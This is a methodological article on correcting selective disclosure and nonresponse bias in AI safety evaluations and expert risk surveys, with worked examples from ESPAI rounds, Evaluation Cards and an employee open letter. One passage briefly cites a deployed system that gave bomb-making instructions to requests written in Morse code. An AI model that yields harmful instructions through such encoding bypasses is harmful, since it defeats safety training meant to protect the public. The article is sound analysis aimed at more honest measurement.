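# Estimating overall AI safety findings from partly disclosed evaluations and surveys

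## What is being estimated, and how missing results distort it

Public knowledge about the safety of advanced AI comes largely from safety evaluations and expert surveys. In a safety evaluation, a developer or an outside body tests a model for dangerous capabilities or for failures such as complying with a harmful request. In an expert survey, researchers ask people who work on AI how likely they think a catastrophe is, or when they expect machines to outperform humans. The available results are usually incomplete, because developers publish only some of their evaluations and most experts invited to take a survey never answer. Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in household surveys and clinical trials, and many of their methods apply here.

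Evaluators test for a model's capabilities and for its propensities, meaning its tendency to use those capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists capabilities including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation and the ability to act autonomously. Developers publish a selection of the results in a model card or system card, the document that accompanies a release. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the developer reports it selectively, and that companies have strong incentives to influence what is reported. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the same problem and treats it as a general difficulty of governing by disclosure.

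The largest of the surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run in several rounds since 2016. Its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, a minority of the researchers invited. Survey methodologists use "unit nonresponse" for a person who does not answer the survey at all, and "item nonresponse" for a question skipped by someone who takes part. Evaluations have equivalents of both, since a developer may leave a test out of the model card entirely, or mention the test but omit the score, the sample size or the conditions. The second kind of omission is common. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described various features of the work, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had.

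### Choosing the target quantity

The target quantity is the figure the analyst wants for the whole group, and the error in a published number is measured against it. For evaluations, the obvious target is the failure rate over all the tests the developer ran. A regulator might care more about a different number, the failure rate over all the tests the developer should have run. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after release. The public could have missed this flaw even if the developer had published every test result.

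Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations and its model fails 20. The developer also skips 25 that a competent assessor would have demanded, 10 of which the model would have failed. The failure rate is 20% for the tests run and 30 out of 125, or 24%, for the tests that should have been run. Publishing every result would reveal only the 20% rate. It also would not settle who decides which tests should be run, a decision that depends partly on judgments about which harms matter. A simple failure rate is also a limited target because it gives a failed bioweapons test the same weight as a failed politeness test.

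Collections of published results define another group. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers public evaluation results from a community repository. The paper acknowledges that these results probably differ systematically from those that never entered the repository.

"All experts" is equally ambiguous. It could mean everyone the survey team invited, everyone who publishes on machine learning, or everyone who has studied AI risk in particular. The estimate can depend heavily on which group is meant. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a question adapted from the 2023 ESPAI about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The audience's mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers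 who had answered the original question. The difference in populations explains only some of that gap, because the Harvard question was worded differently, used fixed answer bands, and came more than two years later. Still, an analyst who pooled the two groups would get an average that described neither. The choice of statistic also matters. The researchers' median was 5%, less than a third of their mean, so there are at least two defensible estimates of "what experts think" even before considering the people who did not reply.

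### A hundred evaluations, 72 of them public

In this example, the target is the failure rate over all evaluations run. The invented developer ran 100 evaluations, 20 of which were failures, and it publishes 80% of its passes and 40% of its failures.

| | Evaluations run | Share published | Evaluations published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| Failures | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| All | 100 | 72% | 72 |

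The model fails 20% of the time, but readers who see 8 failures in 72 published results conclude that the rate is 11%. Every published score is accurate, and the developer has released nearly three quarters of its results, which would be generous by most standards.

Readers see a failure rate of 11% instead of 20% because the developer published 80% of its passes but only 40% of its failures. Had it published 75% of each, readers would have seen 60 passes and 15 failures and calculated the correct rate of 20%, even with 25 results unpublished. A more secretive company that published 20% of its passes and 10% of its failures would show readers 16 passes and 2 failures, which is again a failure rate of 11%. The first company publishes four times as many results as the second, but both mislead readers by the same amount because each is twice as likely to publish a pass as a failure.

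### The size of the error in general

A short formula covers all such cases. Write *y*ᵢ for the result of evaluation *i*, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and *p*ᵢ for its disclosure probability, the chance that the developer publishes it. Let ȳ be the true failure rate over all *N* evaluations and p̄ the mean disclosure probability. Each evaluation enters the published set in proportion to its *p*ᵢ, so the published mean will on average be about

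Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ

The covariance of two quantities, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is the mean of their products minus the product of their means:

cov(*p*, *y*) = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ − p̄ȳ

Divide the top and bottom of the first expression by *N*. The bottom becomes p̄. The top becomes the mean of the products, which by the second expression equals cov(*p*, *y*) + p̄ȳ. Hence

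published mean ≈ ȳ + cov(*p*, *y*) / p̄

and the bias, the published mean minus the true one, is the covariance divided by the mean disclosure probability.

In the example, each of the 20 failures has a disclosure probability of 0.40 and the passes add nothing, so the mean of the products is 20 × 0.40 / 100 = 0.08. The product of the means is 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144. The covariance is the difference, −0.064. Dividing it by the mean disclosure probability, 0.72, gives −0.089, so readers saw a failure rate of 11%, which is 8.9 percentage points below the actual 20%.

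*Unit non-response*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the same derivation for surveys, with people in place of evaluations and the chance of responding in place of the chance of publication. In surveys, the covariance can easily have the opposite sign. If worried experts are more likely to answer, it is positive and the survey overstates how worried experts are. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the formula to Bethlehem in 1988 and note that it is an approximation, since the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, makes the formula exact by replacing each probability with 1 if the value came in and 0 if it did not. The result is an algebraic identity that needs no assumption about why anything is missing.

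The covariance depends on results that outsiders cannot see. Flygare and Hedlin avoided this problem by asking people about facts for which they already held official records. In a mail survey in the Swedish city of Solna, 41% of the people sampled replied, and the respondents' mean income was about 383,000 kronor, against 352,000 for the whole sample. In a smaller survey of a university psychology department, only 28% replied, yet respondents and nonrespondents had almost identical salaries, so the survey with the lower response rate had the smaller error. Two surveys are weak evidence by themselves, but the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias, so a low response rate makes a large error possible but does not show that there is one.

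### Why a larger sample does not help

The bias does not shrink as the number of results grows. If the invented developer ran 10,000 evaluations and disclosed passes and failures at the same rates as before, it would publish 6,400 passes and 800 failures. Readers would still compute a failure rate of 11%, but with more certainty. The textbook 95% confidence interval for 8 failures in 72 results runs from about 4% to 18%. Formulas better suited to small counts raise the upper limit to roughly 20%, so the interval might just include the true rate. For 800 failures in 7,200 results, the interval runs from 10.4% to 11.8%, well below the true rate.

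The interval fails because it accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation between random draws from the same population. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated draws. In the example, the developer chose to leave out the 28 missing evaluations, so the disclosed ones are not a random sample, and the formula has no term for that choice.

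Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show the problem unusually clearly, because they can be checked against official counts of doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with those counts. One recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points, with confidence intervals too narrow to see on a chart. At its worst, it was about as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Another survey, by the polling firm Ipsos, used a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a random sample of addresses. It was off by about 4 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found similar errors in Germany,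 where 29 of 34 surveys missed the official vaccination rate by more than their confidence intervals allowed.

Under Meng's identity, the error is zero when the whole population is on record, so extra data help if they bring the published share close to 100%. At lower shares, a modest random sample can be more accurate than a huge self-selected one. Meng estimates that 2.3 million self-reported voting preferences from before the 2016 US presidential election were about as informative as a random sample of 400.

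*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, points out that this framework leaves out every source of survey error other than biased sampling. Meng accepts a version of this limit, saying that the identity applies where the recorded values can be trusted. That condition is a serious one for evaluations, because if the testers did not try hard enough to draw out a capability, the result is recorded as a pass, and publishing all 100 results would not correct the error.

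### Missing for what reason?

Whether an analyst can correct a published figure depends on why the other results are missing. The standard classification of missing data goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when it is safe to ignore the process that removed the data. The classification now has three categories. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) observe in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and that later authors have used "missing at random" in more than one sense.

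Data are **missing completely at random** when the chance of a value being missing is unrelated to the value itself or to anything else of interest. A survey team creates such gaps deliberately when it randomly assigns each respondent one of several wordings of a question, so that only chance determines which answers are missing. Evaluation data would also meet this condition if a storage fault wiped the logs of a few tests regardless of their content. The average of the remaining data is then unbiased but less precise. Developers' decisions about which results to publish will rarely meet this condition.

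Data are **missing at random** when the chance of a value being missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. Despite the name, the raw average can still be badly off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If familiar experts are also more likely to answer surveys, which is plausible, the raw average overstates concern. But the respondents at each level of familiarity can stand in for the nonrespondents at that level if the analyst knows how familiar each invited expert is, and if concern is unrelated to who answers among equally familiar experts.

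A publication rule that depends on topic alone would do the same for evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to share evaluation results publicly while taking care over information hazards (details that could help someone do harm). Suppose 40 of the 100 evaluations concern biology and chemistry, and 16 of those are failures, while the other 60 include 4 failures. The developer publishes all of the second group and half of the first, chosen without regard to the result. Readers see 12 failures in 80 results, or 15%. However, the rate they see within biology and chemistry is correct, at 40%, and readers who know that these tests made up 40 of the 100 can recombine the two groups to recover the overall rate of 20%.

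Data are **missing not at random** when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. For example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer a survey in the early 2010s because he thought talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided, so the opinion he held kept it out of the results. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports the survey, quotes his refusal to respond to "such a biased questionnaire".

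Evaluations can go missing in the same way without bad faith. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. Transcripts in which the model explains how to make a toxin are dangerous to publish and refusals are not, so a conscientious editor would withhold mostly failures. Less conscientious reporting has the same effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes developers who report only the results of tests with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it might be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

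Whether results are missing at random or missing not at random depends on what the analyst knows. Someone who had read Dreyfus's books could have predicted both his view and his refusal. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll of 53 specialists on research priorities, was anonymous, so its organisers lacked the information to check whether respondents favoured their own fields. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) explain in *Missing data* that an analyst can test whether observed characteristics predict who is missing, but can never definitively distinguish the two categories, because that would require the missing values.

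Evidence from outside a survey can sometimes show how people who declined to take part differ from those who answered. The National Research Council describes a study of the American Time Use Survey, which draws its sample from people who have already taken part in another government survey. That earlier survey had a supplement on volunteering, which gave researchers information on people who later declined. Volunteers were more likely to answer surveys than other people, even within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments for characteristics such as age and sex could not remove the resulting error.

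## Establishing what was left out

Before correcting a published figure, an analyst needs to know how many results are missing and at what stage each dropped out, because the causes differ by stage. A researcher whose invitation bounced never saw the survey, while one who quit after three pages may have disliked what they read. Missing results are easier to trace in surveys, because the organisers start with a list of the people they invited. For safety evaluations, outsiders have to reconstruct a comparable list themselves.

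### From 20,066 addresses to 2,778 respondents

The 2023 ESPAI team wanted to survey researchers who had recently published at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find. AI Impacts lists 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed, and reports that 2,778 people answered at least one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,650 of them finished the survey. AI Impacts also estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which implies that roughly 3,270 people looked.

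| Stage | Number | Share of all addresses | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the team wrote to | 20,066 | 100% | – |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 92% | 100% |
| Looked at the questions (implied) | about 3,270 | 16% | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 14% | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 13% | 14% |

The published response rate of 15% is the number of respondents divided by the number of working addresses. Someone who wanted to make the survey look better could truthfully say that 85% of the people who looked at the questions answered some of them, but that figure excludes nearly all the nonrespondents, because they never looked at the questions.

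The 15% response rate follows the usual definition, which divides respondents by the eligible people who received the survey, although a working address does not prove that anyone read the message. It is a fair measure of how well the invitation worked, but it is less useful for counting missing answers. If the target is the mean answer of all recent authors at those venues, the 1,607 researchers whose messages bounced still belong to the target group. Including them, 17,288 answers are missing. The real number is higher because the table omits authors whose addresses the team could not find.

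The stages also limit some explanations for the gap. Of the 15,681 people with working addresses who answered nothing, only about 490 had looked at the questions. The other 97% cannot have left because of the questions, though some may have guessed the contents from the survey's name or an earlier round. AI Impacts says the invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. It also says that people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and that extinction first came up on the third. So at most about 490 people, and probably far fewer, quit over the extinction questions before answering anything.

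Selecting invitees by publication venue leaves out some experts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the survey authors' view that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round. Those companies publish less and less at the six venues, so their staff are less likely to be invited, and even a 100% response rate would not have included people who were never invited.

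### Comparing response rates between surveys

Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents for the analysis.

The response rate among eligible people depends on an assumption about how many of the invitees who never replied were eligible. The team received 2,052 replies and discarded 472 of them (23%) because they came from people invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Dividing 1,580 by all 19,874 invitees gives 8%, but this removes the mistaken invitations from the respondents and leaves them among the invitees. If 23% of all the invitations were also mistakes, about 15,300 eligible people received one and 10% of them replied, the same as the rate for all invitees. If people invited by mistake were only half as likely to reply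 as eligible people, about 12,400 invitees were eligible and 13% of them replied.

The 15% participation rate for 2023 can't be compared directly with the 2024 rate, because it excludes bounced messages and Portfolio does not say how many bounced in 2024. When all addresses are counted for both years, participation fell from 14% to 10%. The number of respondents also fell. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

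Differences between survey teams are harder to remove. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which 524 of 2,652 people took part (20%) and a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 327 of 6,323 did (5%). These percentages measure different things, because the organisers of the 2019 survey sent it to all 2,652 people, while 6,323 is the size of the linguists' target population, which may include people who never heard about the survey.

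Some expert panels have no overall response rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts whom the organisers recruited through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, a public form and outreach through professional networks. They could track the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts, 40% of the panel, came through the last two routes, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the 20% rate cannot be applied to the whole panel.

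Researchers can also exclude responses after collecting them. AI Impacts compares its own survey with a larger one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison, but any account of missing answers should mention exclusions on that scale, because they can shift an average just as refusals can.

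### Questions that most respondents never saw

The 2022 ESPAI had 738 respondents, but only 149 gave a figure on one version of the question about human extinction. Some readers took this to mean that four in five had refused to answer, which could have skewed the result badly.

Most respondents never saw the question. To cover more topics without lengthening the survey, the team shows most questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts. In 2022, another 162 people answered a different version, which asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it, which would mean that at most 165 people saw the version with 149 answers and at most 16 of them skipped it.

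Random assignment does not explain every missing answer, however. Only 536 of the 738 respondents, or 73%, finished the 2022 survey. The team also asked all participants a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" among the possible outcomes. Of the 738 respondents, 559 answered it and 179, about a quarter, did not. The critics were therefore wrong about mass refusal, but the 2022 survey did lose a substantial minority of its respondents.

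The 2023 round lost far fewer answers from people who took part. The broader question had 2,704 answers, from 97% of respondents. The three versions of the extinction question had 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, a total of 2,637, or 95% of respondents. That leaves 141 respondents who answered no version, while 15,681 people at working addresses did not take part at all. Almost all the missing answers in 2023 therefore come from unit nonresponse, and an analyst should look for bias there.

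A short calculation keeps the different kinds of gap apart. For any question,

share of eligible people with an answer = response rate × share of respondents assigned the question × share of those assigned who answered

The most widely assigned extinction question in 2023 received 1,321 answers from 18,459 working addresses, or about 7%. This agrees with multiplying the survey's response rate (0.15), the share of respondents assigned the question (0.50), and the share of those who answered it (0.95). The team assigned the question at random, so any bias has to come from who responded to the survey and who skipped the question.

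Random assignment can still reduce precision considerably. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an average based on 149 answers has a margin more than twice as wide as one based on 738. Pooling the versions narrows the margin but mixes answers to different questions. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI in general. Among those whose version named loss of control as the cause, 51% did, even though a catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than one from any cause. The gap could be due to chance or to wording. Among people asked about the next 100 years, the share was 41%. Portfolio gives a pooled mean of 18.2% for the 2024 round, based on 1,489 answers. Anyone using a figure like that should record which versions went into it.

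### Reconstructing the list of evaluations

Developers don't publish a full list of the evaluations they run. An analyst can start one from the tests named in the model card, including those reported without scores. The analyst can then add tests from the developer's cards for earlier models, tests it promised in its safety framework, and tests mentioned by outside evaluators who had access before release. Each entry needs a note on how strong the evidence is that the test took place.

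Take the invented developer from the previous section, which ran 100 evaluations and published 72. Suppose an outsider compiles the following list.

| Evidence | Evaluations on the list | Actually run |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 72 | 72 |
| Named in the model card without a score | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by an outside evaluator, no score | 5 | 5 |
| Reported for the previous model, absent from the new card | 8 | 5 |
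| No public trace | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 95 | 100 |

The outsider can be confident that 87 evaluations took place, so at least 15 results are missing. If the eight tests from the previous card also took place, 23 are missing. The outsider would therefore estimate that the developer has published between 76% and 83% of its results. The true share is 72%, and both estimates are too high because eight evaluations left no public trace. A list like this gives a minimum for the number of missing results if it counts only tests that certainly took place, but it cannot give a maximum.

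A public record of planned tests, made before anyone runs them, would largely solve this problem. The database described in *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a record, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The database is new, so the empty field may partly reflect how its builders collect information. Still, an analyst cannot use the database to compare plans with results.

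The analyst also has to decide what counts as one evaluation, because a single name can cover a family of tests, one test in that family or one part of a test. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of a score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 that is labelled "MATH" but comes from a subset called MATH-500. Suppose a developer runs a ten-part biology test and publishes only the average. No results are missing if the analyst counts whole tests, but ten are missing if the analyst counts parts. Either unit works, but the published and unpublished columns have to use the same one.

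Model versions also make it hard to tell which results are missing. Public sources may list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and an analyst who treats these as three models will see gaps that do not exist. The opposite mistake is to merge results from different versions. A developer may test an early version of a model, continue training it, and release a version that behaves differently, so a good score for the early version does not fill the gap for the released one.

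### Gaps in the public record

*Evaluation Cards* also measures how much information accompanies published results. Its database covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations (the paper gives both 101,843 and 101,955 as the total number of results). The researchers matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then checked which details were present.

The researchers first looked for the settings needed to rerun a test. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was missing from 93.9%. Tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, also need details about the test plan and its limits, but none of the entries had them. The median benchmark's documentation had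 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for.

These percentages describe missing context and do not estimate how many results developers have withheld. When a score is reported without context such as the temperature, the analyst still has the score but cannot tell whether it is comparable with another one, or whether it came from a serious attempt to make the model fail.

It is often clearer who reported a result than how they got it. The database has 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark with at least one result, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported results. Developers and outsiders had both reported on 180 pairs, which allows a direct comparison. For these pairs, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries included only 16.6% of them on average.

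When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (52%). Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a difference that large. The paper reports both figures, which give very different impressions of how reliable the scores are if quoted without their denominators. The groups are also not a random sample. Outsiders may choose to repeat a test because the original score surprised them.

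The database also shows why an analyst should not treat every blank as a withheld result. Its 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks make about 3.7 million possible pairs, of which 1.4% have a result. Nobody has tested most of the other pairs, and nobody had reason to. A small Portuguese translation model, for example, does not need to be tested on writing Python. A blank may also be a published result that is missing from the database, since the collection favours English-language benchmarks and the largest models. A blank is evidence of an unpublished result only if the test is on the analyst's list of tests that probably took place.

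Some kinds of test are probably missing from the published record. *Evaluation Cards* found that 0.8% of safety benchmark results and 15.1% of agent benchmark results had been reported only by the developer. These percentages cover only published results, mostly on benchmarks that others can use, so the lower figure for safety does not establish that outsiders check safety scores more often overall. If a developer writes its own test of whether a model helps with bioweapons and keeps the questions and score private, neither percentage includes that test.

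### Results that are not out yet

Some results are missing only because their owners have not finished publishing them. For example, the 2024 ESPAI team collected answers in December 2024 and, according to Portfolio, published the results about 21 months later, in September 2026. AI Impacts had promised in the survey's *FAQ*, posted on its blog on 31 October 2025, that the results were coming soon. In the previous round, the survey closed on 24 October 2023 and a summary was on the blog by 4 January 2024, less than three months later.

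Because of the delay, the latest published median for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5% in early 2026, although the team already held newer answers with a median of 10%. Respondents' estimate of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people had also moved, from 2047 to 2042.

Nothing suggests that the team held the results back because of what they showed, but until the results appeared, outsiders could not tell whether they ever would. The same is true of an evaluation that a developer says it will describe in a later report. The practical answer is to record the study as run but unpublished, date the estimate, and revise it when the result arrives. The collection date needs recording too, because plotting the 2024 survey at its publication date would present researchers' opinions from almost two years earlier as opinions from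 2026.

### What to record before estimating

- The target quantity, and the unit being counted: people, questions, whole tests or parts of tests.
- Where the list of people or tests came from, and who or what could never have been on it.
- The number remaining at every stage, including bounced invitations and exclusions after collection, with the denominator next to each percentage.
- For each survey question, how many people the organisers assigned it to, how many saw it and how many answered, with different wordings kept separate.
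- For each evaluation, the evidence that it took place, the exact model version, whether safeguards were on, who ran the test, and whether the score, sample size and settings are public.
- The dates of collection and publication, and any results known to exist but not yet out.
- Which of these numbers come directly from a source, which the analyst has calculated, and which are guesses.

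## Limits that need no assumption about the missing answers

Once an analyst knows how many answers are missing, the most cautious next step is to find the lowest and highest values the target quantity could take. The analyst calculates the quantity twice, filling every gap first with the lowest possible answer and then with the highest, to get the worst-case bounds. If the recorded answers are accurate and the count of missing ones is right, the true figure must lie within these bounds.

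The method is older than most of the literature on nonresponse. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) notes that three statisticians used it in 1954 to assess the Kinsey survey of sexual behaviour, and that later researchers dropped the method. Manski, an economist, revived it from 1989 onwards.

### Means and proportions

Write *r* for the response rate, *m* for the respondents' mean, and *L* and *H* for the lowest and highest answers the question allows. The mean of the whole group combines the answers that came in with those that did not:

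group mean = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × mean of the missing answers

Only the last term is unknown, and it cannot be below *L* or above *H*. Hence

lower limit = *rm* + (1 − *r*)*L*

upper limit = *rm* + (1 − *r*)*H*

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper limit gives a width of (1 − *r*)(*H* − *L*), which is the missing share times the range of possible answers. Like the bias, this width does not shrink if the sample grows but the response rate stays the same.

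For a proportion, each answer counts as 1 or 0, so the limits are *rm* and *rm* + (1 − *r*), and the width between them is the missing share. For the developer that published 72 of its 100 evaluations, 8 of them failures, the failure rate across all 100 must lie between 8% and 36%.

Horowitz and Manski apply the formula to an American employment survey that set out to interview 6,812 people. In 1991 the employment status of 5,556 of them was known, and 78% of those had jobs. With 18% of the answers missing, the employment rate for the whole group was between 63.6% and 82.1%. Allowing for sampling error moved each limit outwards by only about one percentage point.

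The limits are much wider for most surveys about AI risk. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and his own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The second asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. He received 44 replies, with a mean of about 0.4.

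Those replies add up to 44 × 0.4 = 17.6. If the other 73 people had all answered 0, the mean for all recipients would be 17.6 / 117, or 0.15. If they had all answered 1, it would be 90.6 / 117, or 0.77. The survey alone therefore shows only that the recipients' mean probability is between 15% and 77%. One respondent gave a range, 0.1 to 0.9. An analyst can treat that reply as partly missing and use 0.1 for the lower limit and 0.9 for the upper, which changes the limits by less than 0.01.

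The figure of 117 recipients is a bigger problem. Worst-case limits require no assumption about what the missing people think, but they depend on how many there are. Bensinger calls the figure "quite approximate", because he relied on contacts at several organisations to pass the survey on. At OpenAI, his contact posted it in a chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many of them fitted the description. If there were actually 100 recipients, the limits would be 0.18 and 0.74, and with 140 they would be 0.13 and 0.81.

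Bensinger also used the survey to check a prediction he had made in 2017, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim similar to the one in his first question. Of the 19 respondents he counted for this check, 11 (58%) did. He thought the result partly reflected changes in the field but also cast some doubt on his original claim. If the response rate in this group was 38%, as in the whole survey, the share among everyone surveyed in the group could have been from 22% to 84%. The prediction could therefore still have been right, and doubting it requires an assumption about the people who did not reply.

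### Medians

Surveys about AI risk often report medians, which follow a different rule. Imagine lining up everyone in the group from the lowest answer to the highest. The median is the answer in the middle. If every nonrespondent belongs at the low end, they fill the first 1 − *r* of the line, and the middle person is the respondent at quantile 1 − 1/(2*r*), where a quantile is the fraction of respondents at or below a given answer. If every nonrespondent belongs at the high end, the middle person is the respondent at quantile 1/(2*r*). So the group's median lies between

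the respondents' 1 − 1/(2*r*) quantile and their 1/(2*r*) quantile.

At a response rate of 80%, the median for everyone surveyed must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers received. At 50%, it must lie between the lowest and highest answers received. Below 50%, nonrespondents are a majority and could place the median anywhere on the scale. Bensinger's respondents had a median of 0.3 on the second question, but the median for everyone he wrote to could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

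The two kinds of nonresponse in the 2023 ESPAI fall on opposite sides of this threshold. About 5% of participants left before the end, so *r* is 0.95 and the median for all participants must lie between the 47.4th and 52.6th percentiles of the answers. AI Impacts makes nearly the same calculation for the case that worries critics, in which the least concerned people leave. It also supposes that another 5% skip the extinction question, which lowers the median to about the 45th percentile. The answer at that percentile is still 5%, the same as the published median, so dropout by unconcerned participants cannot explain the result.

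The same rule gives no useful limits on the median once the 85% of contacted researchers who never took part are counted as missing. With *r* at 0.15, the formula gives quantiles of −2.3 and 3.3, which are outside the possible range of 0 to 1. AI Impacts has to defend the 5% median against unit nonresponse with other evidence, such as the finding that respondents who had given the topic little thought also had a median of 5%.

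The mean at least has limits, though they are too wide to be much help. Respondents' mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 16.2%, and about 14% of the contacted researchers who were assigned that question answered it. The mean for everyone assigned the question is therefore between 2% and 88%. The upper limit exists only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. When a survey asks in what year machines will outperform people, there is no latest possible answer, so a few missing replies leave the mean with no upper limit. A median is safer for such questions if more than half the group answers.

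### A minimum share from a public letter

Sometimes an analyst can count only the people who agree. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Employees could sign the letter but had no way to register opposition, so the number of signatures divided by the number of employees is a lower limit on support, and the upper limit stays near 100%.

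Signatures are easy to count, although the number kept growing. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on 28 July, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Simon Willison's weblog later put the total at 1,324. Staff numbers are harder to find. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the page for each company's name and took staff numbers from LinkedIn on 28 July. The table compares Trask's figures with those from two other sources. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes Anthropic's staff number from the company's stock-market filing, and Fortune (2026) repeats a March press report on OpenAI's current and planned headcount.

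| Company | Signers | Staff | Source of staff number | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | LinkedIn, July | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,300 | Company filing, September | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | LinkedIn, July | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | about 8,000 | Planned headcount | 4.4% |
| OpenAI | 350 | about 4,500 | Press report, March | 7.8% |

The two sources nearly agree for Anthropic, but OpenAI's minimum share more than doubles depending on which staff number is used. OpenAI's staff numbers may differ because LinkedIn profiles include contractors and former employees, or because the company grew quickly after March. The largest credible staff number gives a safe minimum, which is 3.3% here.

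Trask also reports 199 signers out of 10,219 staff, or 1.9%, for "Google / DeepMind". This is not a valid minimum for either, because the signers and the staff have to come from the same group. Mowshowitz reads the staff number as DeepMind's, but the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, and Google as a whole employs many times more people. The same caution applies on a small scale to Anthropic, whose signers include at least one consultant. Dividing the total number of signatures by the staff of these three companies would not give a valid minimum either, because Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that signers came from nearly a dozen companies.

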